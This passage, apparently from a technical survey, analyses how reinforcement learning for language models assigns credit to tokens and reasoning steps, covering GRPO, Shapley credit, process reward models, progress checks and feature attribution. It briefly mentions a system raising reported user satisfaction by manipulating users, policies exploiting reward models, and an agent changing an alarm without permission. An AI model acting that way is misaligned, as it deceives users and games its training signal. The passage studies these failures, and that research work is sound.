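| Route | True return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, better action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
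| Left, worse action | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Right, better action | ⅔ | ½ + ⅔ = 1⅙ | ½ + ⅙ = ⅔ |
| Right, worse action | ½ | ½ + ½ = 1 | ½ + 0 = ½ |

A policy that maximises the sum of Q-values goes right and loses ⅓. The sums of advantages equal the true returns because *J*(μ) happens to be 0 here.

Even with advantages, each step must also be credited with the later rewards. Under μ, going right has an advantage of ½ and going left has an advantage of 0, because μ would waste the opportunity on the left. If training credited each move with only its own advantage, the policy would learn to go right and miss that opportunity. The current policy's advantages would give the correct gradient without later rewards, but they change with every update.

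If the advantages are estimated with a root-mean-square error of *e*, the theorem still bounds the trained policy's extra shortfall by 2*H*√*C* · *e*, where *H* is the number of steps and *C* measures how well the data used to estimate the error cover other policies. For text with full prefixes, *C* can be extremely large. Even a valid step reward can be useless. If μ never reaches a right answer from any unfinished prefix, its values there are all zero, and its advantages are just the original outcome reward on the last token.

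### Methods that redistribute the reward

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) divides the return of one recorded run among its actions. The method replaces various sets of actions with actions from a baseline policy and replays the run. An action's share is its Shapley value, a weighted average of how much replacing it lowers the return, taken over all the sets of other actions that could be replaced alongside it. When a replay is in the same state and takes the same action as the recorded run, it reuses the recorded outcome, so luck that affects both runs cancels. The shares add up to the recorded return minus the return when the baseline policy chooses every action.

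Li and colleagues also state a lemma that weighting each action's gradient by its own share gives the same expected update as weighting it by the whole return. The two-token language gives a different result. Let AA score 1 and everything else 0, let the policy choose at random, and use the same policy as the baseline. Averaged over replays, the shares are

| Response | First token | Second token | Total |
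|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| AB | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.25 |

After an opening A, a second A is worth 1 more than a B, but its share is only 0.75 higher. The other 0.25 is in the opening token's share, which depends on what came after it. The update here is still in the right direction, but a quarter too small. Giving every token the sum of the shares would restore the correct expected gradient, but it would also make credit uniform again.

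The Shapley method did well on small tasks with noise or long delays. One 100-step task offered a choice between a branch where skill determined the reward and a branch where luck did. Several older methods matched or beat the Shapley method when rewards had no added noise, but it did best when the noise had a standard deviation of 3. In a chain where a tempting shortcut ended the episode early, it was the only method that still learned with more than 10 steps, though it needed a second component that replayed the runs with the largest shares. With 16 replays for each run, it needed fewer episodes but no less total simulation.

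Each step's share of the credit also depends on the baseline. In a 13-step puzzle with a key and a locked door, the steps got nearly equal credit when the baseline was random. When the baseline could already navigate, the steps after the door got almost none.

In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) use a reference solution to avoid replays. After each segment of the model's reasoning, they compute the probability the model assigns to the reference answer and the reference solution, and credit the segment with the change. They scale these credits to sum to 1 and multiply each token's gradient by its resulting weight and the response's advantage. They argue that making the credits sum to 1 preserves the original return and therefore the best policy.

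This argument holds for rewards that training passes back to earlier tokens, but in this update each token gets only its own weight. Weights of 0 for the first token and 1 for the second also sum to 1. With those weights, if only BA scores 1, the first token would never improve, and the model's average score would level off at 0.5.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also criticise a GRPO variant that divides by a fixed number of tokens, because its token weights do not sum to 1, but a fixed divisor changes only the step size. Dividing by each response's length makes the weights sum to 1, but it gives each token in a right answer of 100 tokens ten times the weight of a token in a right answer of 1,000. This favours short answers among those that are right and long answers among those that are wrong, because the penalty per token also shrinks with length.

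On a 4-billion-parameter model, RREDCoT scored higher than GRPO on four of five mathematics tests but used 1.5 to 2 times as much computation. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition, RREDCoT scored 90.8% and GRPO 85.0%, but on the 2025 problems RREDCoT scored 58.3% and GRPO 60.0%. The reference solutions contain information about intermediate steps that a pass/fail reward lacks, so the gains may come from this information as well as from the way the method divides credit.

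Entropy-based methods such as GTPO instead rely on how uncertain the policy was about the next token. In the simplest form, a token's weight is the policy's entropy at the prefix before it. This entropy doesn't depend on which token comes next, so it changes the size of the update at that prefix but not which next tokens become more likely. A network uses the same parameters for all prefixes, however, so the weights change which prefixes it favors when their updates conflict. Scaling the weights to a fixed sum over each response adds another problem, because a token's weight then also depends on the policy's confidence in the later text, which the token may have influenced.

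### The cancellation hypothesis

GRPO works well even with modest batches, whose averages are far from exact. To find out how, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, measured the log probability of every token in a batch before and after one GRPO update. Nearly half the tokens moved against the sign of their response's advantage. Successful and failed responses had almost the same proportions of tokens that became more and less likely, and the sizes of the changes were also almost the same. This "token flipping" mostly disappeared when they trained on successes alone, so it depends on having both successes and failures in the update.

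It can happen because all tokens share the model's parameters. Let *g*ⱼ be the gradient of token *j*'s log probability, *A*ⱼ its response's advantage, *N* the number of tokens in the batch and η the step size. To first order, one update changes the token's log probability by

Δlog *p*ⱼ ≈ (η/*N*) [*A*ⱼ‖*g*ⱼ‖² + Σₖ≠ⱼ *A*ₖ⟨*g*ⱼ, *g*ₖ⟩]

The term *A*ⱼ‖*g*ⱼ‖² is the effect of token *j*'s own advantage. The sum adds the effects of all the other tokens. The inner product ⟨*g*ⱼ, *g*ₖ⟩ is positive if making token *k* more likely also makes token *j* more likely.

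Cheng and colleagues approximate this coupling using only the network's output layer. It becomes the product of two numbers. One is the similarity of the network's internal representations at the two positions, which is generally positive. The other compares the predictions there. If both positions contain the same token *o*, it is approximately

(1 − πⱼ(*o*))(1 − πₖ(*o*))

Two copies of a token that each had a probability of 0.2 have a coupling of 0.64, whereas two copies with a probability of 0.95 have a coupling of 0.0025. The coupling between different tokens is usually near zero, although it can be strongly negative when they compete for the same place. The approximation therefore predicts that most coupling is between identical tokens that the model wrote with low confidence.

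To test this, Cheng and colleagues left selected tokens out of an update and checked whether this made another token less likely. It did about 50% of the time when the omitted tokens were random, as expected by chance, and about 75% of the time when they were identical and low-confidence. When the tokens met only one of these two conditions, the rates were about 66% for one condition and 43% for the other. The experiment used plain gradient descent instead of the usual optimiser, Adam, because Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradients. The effect may therefore differ in size in ordinary training.

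Responses to one prompt have many tokens in common, and this leads to the *cancellation hypothesis*. Let *m*ᵢ measure how strongly response *i* contains some token or other feature, and let *m̄* be the group's average. The net signal for that feature is

*S* = Σᵢ *A*ᵢ*m*ᵢ = Σᵢ *A*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ − *m̄*)

The two sums are equal because the advantages in a group add up to zero. *S* is the covariance between advantage and the feature, multiplied by the size of the group. If the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and all copies of a token are equally coupled, the net signals are

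| Where the token appears | Signals | Net |
|---|---|---|
| All four responses | +1 + 1 − 1 − 1 | 0 |
| Both successes and one failure | +1 + 1 − 1 | +1 |
| Both successes only | +1 + 1 | +2 |
| One success only | +1 | +1 |
| Both failures only | −1 − 1 | −2 |

Every token in a response starts with the same credit, but credit cancels for tokens that successes and failures share, and tokens more common in successes end up with a net gain. Consistent with this, updates from successes alone mostly reinforced formatting and template words, while GRPO shifted the gains toward nouns, verbs and conjunctions.

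A token can covary with success without causing it. If both successful attempts contain "hence" and the failures don't, "hence" gets +2. Accidental correlations fade over many groups, but consistent ones remain. If two tokens always appear together, they get the same net signal even if only one of them matters. The token the model gave a lower probability will usually move more because its gradient is larger, so the model's own probabilities affect how credit is split between the two.

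Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the boosted tokens were useful. They sampled 256 continuations after each token and 256 from the prefix before it, then compared the success rates. Boosted tokens had a higher estimated value than suppressed ones in both successful and failed responses, though the average gap in the probability of success was on the order of thousandths. The gap was largest for the 40% of tokens with the highest entropy and smaller for narrower selections, so concentrating on only the most uncertain tokens may discard useful signal. It grew with batch size, and shrank or reversed when nearly all responses had the same reward.

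Common training software can interfere with cancellation because it splits each batch at random into mini-batches and updates the model after each one. If one mini-batch contains the two successes and one of the two failures from the group of four, a token found in all four responses nets +1 instead of 0. The remaining −1 comes only after the model has changed. Cheng and colleagues tried keeping all responses to a prompt in one mini-batch, and collecting responses until successes and failures were both well represented. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

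| Model | Standard batching | Prompts kept together | Rewards balanced | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter model improved the most, but its training had collapsed with standard batching, so much of its gain may come from greater stability. Balancing also discards some responses, which makes training less efficient. Neither change adds information to the labels, since each response still gets a pass or a fail, but grouping the responses differently changes the credit their tokens receive.

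### The value-gradient account

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) explains the success of critic-free training by what happens within each response. A *value gradient* describes how the expected return would change if the network's internal state at some point changed slightly. Backpropagation computes gradients from the end of a calculation to its beginning. If every step from one state to the next were smooth, it would produce an unbiased sample of the value gradient at each step, giving the model detailed credit information without a critic.

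Choosing a token is not smooth, because a slight change in the state usually leaves the chosen token the same. But in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, later positions also read earlier internal states directly through a mechanism called attention. Gradients can flow back along this path. Asadulaev and colleagues bound the error from the missing path through the chosen token by

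*C*√(*H*ₜ / log |*V*|)

where *H*ₜ is the policy's entropy at that point, |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary and *C* is a constant that depends on the network. With 100,000 tokens, the square root is about 0.09 for an entropy of 0.1 and 0.29 for an entropy of 1. These errors accumulate over the rest of the response.

The evidence so far is thin. The exact result assumes continuous actions with added noise, whereas language models choose between discrete tokens. In the main experiment, 20 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model learned to copy one of four labels, with the probability of the right label as the reward. A score combining the estimated quality of the gradient signal with the room for improvement had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the gains from GRPO. But the answer was a single token, so the experiment can't show that attention carries useful credit back through thousands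 of tokens of reasoning.

### How to tell the two accounts apart

Both accounts could be partly right, because the shared parameters in Cheng and colleagues' formula include those of the attention layers. In either case, training creates token-level credit that the label does not contain, through the other responses in the batch or the network's internal connections.

An informative experiment would stop gradients from flowing back through attention to earlier positions while leaving the batches unchanged. If boosted tokens still had a higher estimated value than suppressed ones, the value-gradient account would not be needed to explain that result. When Cheng and colleagues updated only the output layer, where gradients don't pass through attention, about 70% of tokens moved in the same direction as in a full update. Leaving out identical, low-confidence tokens also had almost the same result,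 at 74% and 75%. This suggests that the coupling doesn't depend on attention, but they don't report whether an output-layer update also favours the more valuable tokens.

Cheng and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, leaving attention alone and putting successes and failures in separate mini-batches, and performance dropped substantially. This drop follows from the cancellation hypothesis but not directly from the value-gradient account. However, separate mini-batches also make each update less balanced and more erratic, which could harm training on its own.

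The two accounts also make different predictions about confidence. Coupling between identical tokens is strongest where the model is uncertain, whereas the value-gradient approximation has its smallest error bound where the model is confident. Researchers could therefore group tokens by entropy and measure how well each token's update matches its estimated value. They would need to correct for update size, because tokens with a probability near 1 receive very small updates under either account.

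## Labels for individual reasoning steps

If outcome labels don't determine how much credit each step deserves, developers can collect labels for the steps themselves. A *process reward model* learns from such labels to score each step of a solution. The labels can come from a person who judges whether each step is correct, or from a program that measures how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from that step. A reward model that predicts correctness well may predict this success rate badly, and vice versa.

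### A mistake that the next step repairs

Suppose a model works out 17 × 6 in four steps, makes a mistake in the second and corrects it in the third. A developer makes a *Monte Carlo label* by cutting the solution off after a step, having a model complete it several times and recording how many completions reach the right answer. The last two columns give invented results for eight completions by a strong model and eight by a weak one.

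| Step | Correct so far? | Correct in itself? | Strong model succeeds | Weak model succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 6 = 60 | Yes | Yes | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 7 × 6 = 48 | No | No | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| No, 7 × 6 = 42 | No | Yes | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 60 + 42 = 102 | No | Yes | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Human labels depend on the instructions given to annotators. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) asked annotators to find the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that someone would have to undo to reach the right answer. That step and every later one counted as incorrect, as in the second column. The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025) is closer to the third column because it allows a good step to correct an earlier mistake, but both conventions label 7 × 6 = 48 as incorrect.

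The Monte Carlo label estimates how likely the model writing the completions is to succeed from a given point in the solution. Developers often turn this estimate into a yes or no by counting a step as correct if any completion succeeds. The slip then counts as correct with the strong model but incorrect with the weak one. Even a model that recovers from the slip only 10% of the time has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts.

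*SCAN* (2025) treats the errors in Monte Carlo labels as noise to clean up. An estimate from eight completions is noisy, but even with unlimited completions the slip would still count as correct, because the fraction that reach the right answer would settle at the strong model's chance of recovering, perhaps 75%.

The two kinds of label can also differ for correct steps. Under *VersaPRM*'s rubric, a sound step is acceptable even if it turns out not to help, but its Monte Carlo label is zero if the model never reaches the correct answer from there. Conversely, a step that steals the answer gets a high Monte Carlo label, but a person who reads it can mark it as unacceptable.

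### Human labels and cheaper substitutes

Using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Uesato and colleagues trained one model only on whether its final answers were right and another to imitate solutions written by people. The two models got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But when raters checked solutions with right answers, they found a wrong step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. One of these solutions reached the right number of face masks after stating that there are "2 days in a day". The raters often disagreed, so their percentages are rough. The 19.8% could be anywhere from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether an error counts when only one rater saw it.

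*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder problems from the MATH dataset. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 human step labels, published as PRM800K, and their process-supervised system solved 78% of the test problems, according to *FindTheFlaws* (2025). Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier result to scale. In their data, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, but with more step labels process supervision did better, even when judged only on final answers.

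Human labels are expensive, so later work has mostly looked for substitutes. The Math-Shepherd method popularized Monte Carlo labelling, which needs no annotators, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that the resulting labels depend on the final answer. However, the main experiments in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still use human labels, combining a fifth of PRM800K with solutions that have only outcome labels.

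*ProcessBench* (2024) directly tests whether reward models find errors, using 3,400 solutions, each marked with its first wrong step if it has one. Among solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. Checking the final answer is therefore a much weaker test of the reasoning on olympiad problems than on the grade-school problems that Uesato and colleagues studied.

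### Three kinds of label on the same benchmark

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared process reward models trained on human, model-judged and Monte Carlo labels. The human labels came from PRM800K. The other two kinds were made for the same 860,000 solutions, by having a 72-billion-parameter language model judge each step or by running eight completions from each step. ProcessBench scores are F1, the harmonic mean of how often the reward model finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts one with no errors. In the best-of-8 test, the reward model chooses one of eight solutions, and the score is the percentage of chosen answers that are right.

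| Labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | Olympiad-Bench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Model-judged | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

The reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels did best on GSM8K and far worse on the two hardest sets, as would be expected if it had learned the chance of success. A model nearly always finishes an easy problem correctly from a correct step, so the chance of success closely tracks correctness, but on hard problems it often fails even from a correct step. The Monte Carlo model accepted only 54% of the sound solutions on Omni-MATH, while the model trained on judged labels accepted 95%. Requiring more of the eight completions to succeed before a step counted as correct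 made the results worse.

The comparison between judged and Monte Carlo labels is well controlled because both were applied to the same solutions. The human labels covered different solutions, so their ten-point lead may not be due to the labels alone. ProcessBench also tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, which human annotators typically mark but completions don't measure.

The order reverses in the best-of-8 test, but the scores are only a point apart. Taking the most common answer scores 66.2%, higher than all three. Zhang and colleagues explain that this test gives full credit for a right answer even when the reasoning is flawed, so a reward model that rejects such solutions can lose points. On ProcessBench solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning, the model trained on PRM800K located the error 38% of the time on average, compared with 4% for one trained on Math-Shepherd's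 Monte Carlo labels.

The kind of label also determines how to combine step scores into a score for the solution. If the scores are probabilities that each step is correct, multiplying them is reasonable. If they are chances of eventual success, the last one already accounts for the earlier steps. With the strong model's scores for 17 × 6, the product is 0.75 and the last score is 1. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked better for reward models trained on Monte Carlo labels, and that the product or minimum worked better for those trained on other labels.

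They then kept only the solutions, about 40% of the total, for which the judge and the completions agreed on where the error was. Training on these gave roughly the same ProcessBench score as training on all the judged labels. The filter would discard the worked example, because the judge should flag the slip but the strong model's completions would not reveal it.

### Step scores from outcome labels

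Some methods claim to get step scores from outcome labels without completions. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a language model so that the log ratio between its probability for a whole response and a reference model's probability for it can be used to predict whether the response is right. A step's score is the part of this log ratio that comes from the step's tokens, so how the total is split between steps is a convention, as with DPO token scores.

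Under that convention, the running score after a step is a soft average of the final scores that the reference model's completions would receive, so even a perfect fit would give something close to a Monte Carlo value. The score would drop somewhat at the slip in 17 × 6 and recover at the repair. This may be why adding Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't improve results further.

Zhang and colleagues measured ProcessBench scores of 31.2 and 31.3 for two published models of this type, both named EurusPRM. For the same two models, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) report 34.5 and 46.6 in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, so a gap of a few points between methods in different papers means little. They retrained the method on a newer 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using 197,000 outcome labels, and it scored 41.5. When they asked the same model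 to check the steps without the extra training, it scored 63.8.

*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) labels every step of a solution right or wrong according to the solution's outcome. Uesato and colleagues trained their outcome reward model on the same kind of labels. A model fitted to these labels in the usual way learns the probability that a solution that begins with the given steps will end correctly, which is again a value.

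Sun and colleagues weaken the false labels by adding a "buffer" option between "right" and "wrong". When the copied label is "right", training raises the combined probability of "right" and "buffer", so the model can put a doubtful step in the buffer instead of calling it right. Putting every step there would satisfy every label, so they include the buffer in the sum only at random. They always leave it out for the last step, where the outcome is most informative, and give that step extra weight. The method assumes that the copied labels are right often enough to learn from, and that the model will use the buffer for steps where they are wrong.

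FreePRM scored 53.0, close to the 56.5 of a model trained from the same starting point on human labels. With 20% of the data, it scored 49.1, but 28.5 without the random buffer and the extra weight. The buffer and weight matter as much as the labels do. Scores did not rise steadily with more data. They were 41.7, 44.3 and 46.4 with 40%, 60% and 80% of the data, all lower than with 20%.

### Rewarding a verdict and keeping the checks

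Fan and colleagues' own method, TIPS, trains a model to check solutions. The model reads a problem and a solution, reasons about it, labels each step and then gives a verdict on the answer. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether the step labels are correct. GRPO then gives every token in the output the same advantage, including the step labels. The idea is that checking the steps carefully leads to better verdicts, so rewarding correct verdicts will reinforce careful checking.

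Fan and colleagues support this with a bound from information theory. Let *Y* be the true step labels, *D* the true outcome, *R* the model's internal representation before it reasons, and *Z* its written reasoning. Then

*I*(*Z*; *Y* | *R*) ≥ *H*(*D* | *R*) − *H*_b(*P*ₑ) − *H*(*D* | *Y*, *R*)

The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning adds about the step labels. The terms on the right are the uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning, the entropy of the verdict's error rate *P*ₑ, and the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the step labels are known. Suppose half the solutions are right, the model has no information about the outcome before it reasons, 10% of its verdicts are wrong, and the step labels determine the outcome. The bound is then 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits.

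Reasoning that shows only that there is a mistake somewhere could supply all 0.53 bits. Locating the mistake among eight equally likely steps takes another three bits, which the bound does not guarantee. Two responses with the same verdict also receive the same reward, even if one places the mistake at step 2 and the other at step 7. The outcome labels therefore do not determine the mistake's location unless the model reaches the right verdict by finding the right step.

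In practice, TIPS used 3,200 outcome labels to raise Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on ProcessBench from 63.8 to 77.7, and that of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a version trained to reason at length, from 60.3 to 85.2. Two annotators examined 60 solutions that the weaker trained model had checked. The model had located the first error correctly in 47 of them, and in 38 of those it had also explained the error correctly.

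The gains were smaller for agents. On a test of finding the first error in tool-using runs, three models improved by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. Fan and colleagues attribute this to looser links between steps and outcomes, since an agent can fail by leaving something out, without taking any clearly wrong step.

### Step scores without any labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, do without outcome labels as well. They place a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and read off the probability that a language model gives to each sign. If the first error is at step *j*, the signs should be pluses before *j* and a minus at *j*, so the score for that position is

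*S*(*j*) = log *p*⁻ⱼ + Σₜ<ⱼ log *p*⁺ₜ

Suppose the probabilities of a plus after the four steps of 17 × 6 are 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. Then the probability that the first error is at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the probability of no error is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.19.

Gadetsky and colleagues train a reward model to choose the error positions that give many solutions the highest joint score. Each solution and its proposed step labels serve as an example when scoring the next. The method assumes that the language model's probabilities already reflect whether steps are correct, and that judging solutions together makes them more reliable. However, the joint score sometimes became very high when the labels placed the error at the same position in every solution, regardless of where the real errors were, so they had to add a correction.

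The reward model uPRM scored 58.3, 52.6, 42.7 and 39.8 on the four parts of ProcessBench. The language model it came from scored 49.8, 42.8, 29.4 and 26.6 when it judged each solution separately. The table compares average F1 for all four methods.

| Method | Outcome labels | What links the signal to steps | F1 after training | Starting model, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit rewards, retrained | 197,000 | Log-ratio convention | 41.5 | 63.8 |
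| FreePRM | Math-Shepherd dataset | Copied label plus buffer | 53.0 | 19.9 |
| TIPS, Instruct model | 3,200 | Written checks before a verdict | 77.7 | 63.8 |
| TIPS, Thinking model | 3,200 | Written checks before a verdict | 85.2 | 60.3 |
| uPRM | None | The model's own probabilities | 48.4 | 37.2 |

The starting models and prompts differ, so the comparison within each row is safer than the comparison between rows.

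uPRM did better as a training signal than its F1 suggests. When Gadetsky and colleagues used it as the only reward for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training ran to the end without signs that the model was exploiting the reward. With a reward model trained on human labels for the same solutions, training collapsed within 50 iterations. On another 7-billion-parameter model, both reward models eventually failed. A useful reward therefore need not locate errors accurately, and success in training is weak evidence that the step scores are correct.

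### Where the knowledge of steps comes from

High F1 after training on outcomes could mean that outcome labels are enough to determine which steps are correct, or that the pretrained model could already distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones and training made it more reliable. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation.

Each outcome label contains at most one bit, so the 3,200 labels behind TIPS contain at most 400 bytes, about a few lines of text. A model could hardly learn from them which steps are valid across school and olympiad mathematics. The prompt also defines a correct step, and the untrained models already score above 60. Some larger general models score higher without any process-reward training. Fan and colleagues measured 79.4 for GPT-5.4-Instruct and 87.9 for o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024. The improvement of uPRM shows that training can draw out a model's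 existing knowledge of which steps are valid without any outcome labels.

Different methods also get very different step scores from outcome labels. With 3,200 labels and the same starting model, implicit rewards scored 26.7 and TIPS scored 77.7. A model can get better at predicting outcomes while its step labels get worse. In one of Fan and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at verdicts while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell.

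Removing the written reasoning from TIPS cut the F1 gain from 13.9 points to 0.7. This fits the view that the model's reasoning supplies the knowledge but doesn't prove it, because verdicts also got worse. Without reasoning, the model's outputs hardly varied, so GRPO had few differences to learn from.

Rewarding verdicts still taught the model a checking skill that practice in solving problems did not. When Fan and colleagues trained the same Instruct model to solve problems instead of checking solutions, its ProcessBench score went from 63.8 to 62.8. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes related work, Self-PRM, as showing that models trained by reinforcement learning can learn to judge steps on their own, so Fan and colleagues' result may depend on the model and the training.

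FreePRM is the hardest result to explain if the model already knew how to check solutions, because its starting model scored only 19.9 when prompted. But a model specialised in solving problems may also score low because it is bad at following instructions to check them.

Uesato and colleagues reported the same puzzle in 2022. Their reward models were trained on outcome labels, but agreed with those labels only 77% of the time and with human step labels 85% of the time. Part of the gap could arise because nobody can tell from a correct first step whether the solution will go wrong later. But they found a similar pattern at the final step, where nothing remains to predict. They suggest that recognising correct steps was easier for the model than computing the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a bad step can help produce a highly rated result. For example,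 a system might raise reported user satisfaction by manipulating users.

An invented system of rules would make a cleaner test. If the rules were absent from the model's earlier training data and from the prompt, outcomes would be its only evidence of which steps are valid. A program that implements the rules could check the model's step labels, and the experimenter could vary how often an invalid step still leads to a right answer.

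### Checks on intermediate states

For some agent tasks, software can measure progress directly. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, use tasks for which a set of automatic checks decides whether the final state is right. They run the same checks after every turn. If Φₜ is the fraction of checks that pass after turn *t*, that turn's reward is

*r*ₜ = *c*(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

with *c* = 0.5 in their experiments. The outcome reward comes on top at the end.

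In one example, a user wants the wake-up alarm moved to 06:00 and the Gym and Work alarms switched off. The agent leaves the Work alarm on, so its outcome reward is 0.

| Turn | Checks passed | Reward | Reward from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the list of alarms | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Move the wake-up alarm | 1 of 3 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Switch off Gym | 2 of 3 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Declare the task complete | 2 of 3 | 0 | 0 |

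The rewards have the form of potential shaping, and the environment supplies the potential, which outcome labels alone would not determine. Ma and colleagues also keep the final potential instead of setting it to zero, so a failed attempt that passes two checks scores higher than one that passes none. Under GRPO, a group in which every attempt fails provides no training signal. With a 4-billion-parameter model, 55% of such groups contained differences in progress that ProCredit could use.

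On AppWorld, a set of tasks across simulated phone and web applications, that model completed 71.5% of the standard test tasks after training with ProCredit and 66.3% after GRPO. Adding the final fraction of passed checks to each attempt's score, without crediting individual turns, gave 65.4%. With a 35-billion-parameter model, ProCredit's lead over the best outcome-only method was 0.2 points on this test and 1.4 points on a harder one.

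Ma and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from crediting progress to the turn where it happens. But the timing should make little difference to the average update. The reward from turn *t* on is the outcome plus *c*(Φ_final − Φₜ₋₁), and Φₜ₋₁ is fixed before the agent acts, so it drops out of the average as a shaping potential does. The gain therefore more likely comes from less noisy updates than from a different training goal.

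The method works only where the environment allows checks on intermediate states, and the size of each reward depends on how someone wrote the checks. If two checks covered the Gym alarm instead of one, switching it off would earn half of the progress reward instead of a third. The checks examine only the state, not how the agent reached it, so an agent that changed an alarm without permission would earn the same reward.

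### Several equally good matches

Step rewards can also come from a reference run, which lists the tool calls that a good solution would make. MatchTIR, a training method from 2026, pairs an agent's calls with the reference calls to maximize their total similarity, and rewards each turn for its matched calls. More than one pairing can reach the same highest total.

Suppose the reference contains one search, and the agent searches on turns 1 and 3 with queries that resemble it equally. The total is the same whichever search is matched to the reference, but only the matched turn gets the point. If another attempt at the task earned 0.5 on turn 1, the average for that turn is 0.75 if turn 1 is matched and 0.25 if turn 3 is. The agent's advantage on turn 1 is then +0.25 or −0.25, so the choice between two equally good matches decides whether training encourages or discourages the first search.

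In *Cross-View Correspondence Is a Measurement Intervention*, Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar (2026) checked how often this happens. They generated 800 runs with a released MatchTIR model and computed every optimal matching for the 495 runs with several calls. In 93 of these, or 19%, equally good matchings gave materially different rewards. The ties affected 20 groups of attempts at the same task, and in 14 of these groups at least one advantage changed sign. A second audit with new tasks found sign changes in 14 of 22 affected groups. The released software broke ties in favour of earlier calls, although the matching objective includes no such rule.

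These rates do not describe agent training in general, because half the tasks were chosen for having repeated tool names in the reference. The audit followed the method as its paper describes it, but the public example configuration appears to leave the relevant part switched off. Under that configuration, 6 of 20 groups had sign changes. After the auditors excluded identical calls and tool errors, 7 groups remained, and none had sign changes. Nobody has measured whether the ties affect the trained agent.

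Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar propose keeping an advantage only if it has the same sign under every optimal matching. This rule kept 76% of the nonzero advantages in the first audit and 70% in the second. If the software instead averages over the matchings, the result depends on whether it averages before or after comparing attempts. In 7 of the 20 groups and 8 of the 22, the two orders gave at least one advantage opposite signs.

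## Dividing one model output among its inputs

The loan auditor has to divide 0.3, the gap between one applicant's score of 0.8 and the average application's 0.5. Write *f* for the model, *x* for the applicant's features and *x*′ for the *baseline*, the input that serves as the point of comparison. With *n* features, the shares must satisfy

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)

This requirement is called *completeness*. It is one equation with *n* unknowns, so it leaves *n* − 1 shares free. Explaining a second applicant's score adds another equation, but also another *n* unknown shares.

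Completeness needs a baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a model that outputs the same nonzero number *c* for every input. No feature affects the output, so every share should be zero, but without a baseline, completeness would require the shares to sum to *c*.

### The Shapley value

To settle the free shares, analysts often use the Shapley value, the rule from game theory that Li, Lee and Bareinboim used to divide a run's return among its actions. Start at the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time in a random order, and record how much each switch changes the output. A feature's share is its average change over all possible orders. If *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in the set *S* have switched, the share of feature *i* is

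φᵢ = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in *S* switch before *i*.

Take a model that outputs 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

| Order | Change from *x*₁ | Change from *x*₂ |
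|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ first | 0 | 1 |
| *x*₂ first | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value is popular because it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Completeness: the shares sum to the total change in *v*.
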